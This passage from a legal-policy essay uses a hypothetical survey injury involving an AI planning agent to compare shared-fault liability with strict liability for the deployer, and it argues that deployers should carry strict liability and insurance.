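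Suppose Marta's losses are €100,000, and a court with all the facts would assign 70% of the fault to the contractor, 10% each to the developer and the office, and 10% to her. If each of the other three pays only its own share, she can recover at most €90,000, and only by proving a separate case against each. If she can't prove what the developer did wrong, she gets €80,000. Some legal systems instead let her collect the full €90,000 from any one of the responsible parties.

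Under strict liability, Marta would sue the contractor alone and recover the full €100,000, or €90,000 if the law still deducts her share. The contractor could then claim €20,000 from the developer and the office. It is better placed to argue about a lost message than Marta, who has a broken hip, because it has the contracts, logs and engineers.

Strict liability also affects how often companies send people out. A contractor that pays only for injuries caused by its negligence has little reason to cancel a survey that is dangerous even when run carefully. If it must pay for every injury, it has to consider whether the survey is worth the risk.

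The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage some of those surveys, which can save lives. A small contractor might refuse flood work, and a city might pay more for every job or do without the map. Strict liability could also be unfair if the developer had concealed a fault that no customer could find, although the contractor could then claim the money back. Shared fault gives developers and requesters a more direct reason to be careful.

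For physical injuries to people an agent has sent somewhere, strict liability for the deployer seems the better rule, with the businesses then dividing the bill according to fault. The deployer chose to use the planner, can insure against accidents and can include the premium in its price. Criminal guilt and discipline for the operator should still depend on fault. The EU's product rules already do some of this for manufacturers, but in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI. Until the law changes, a city can put the same terms in its contract and ask for proof of insurance before the planner sends its first message.
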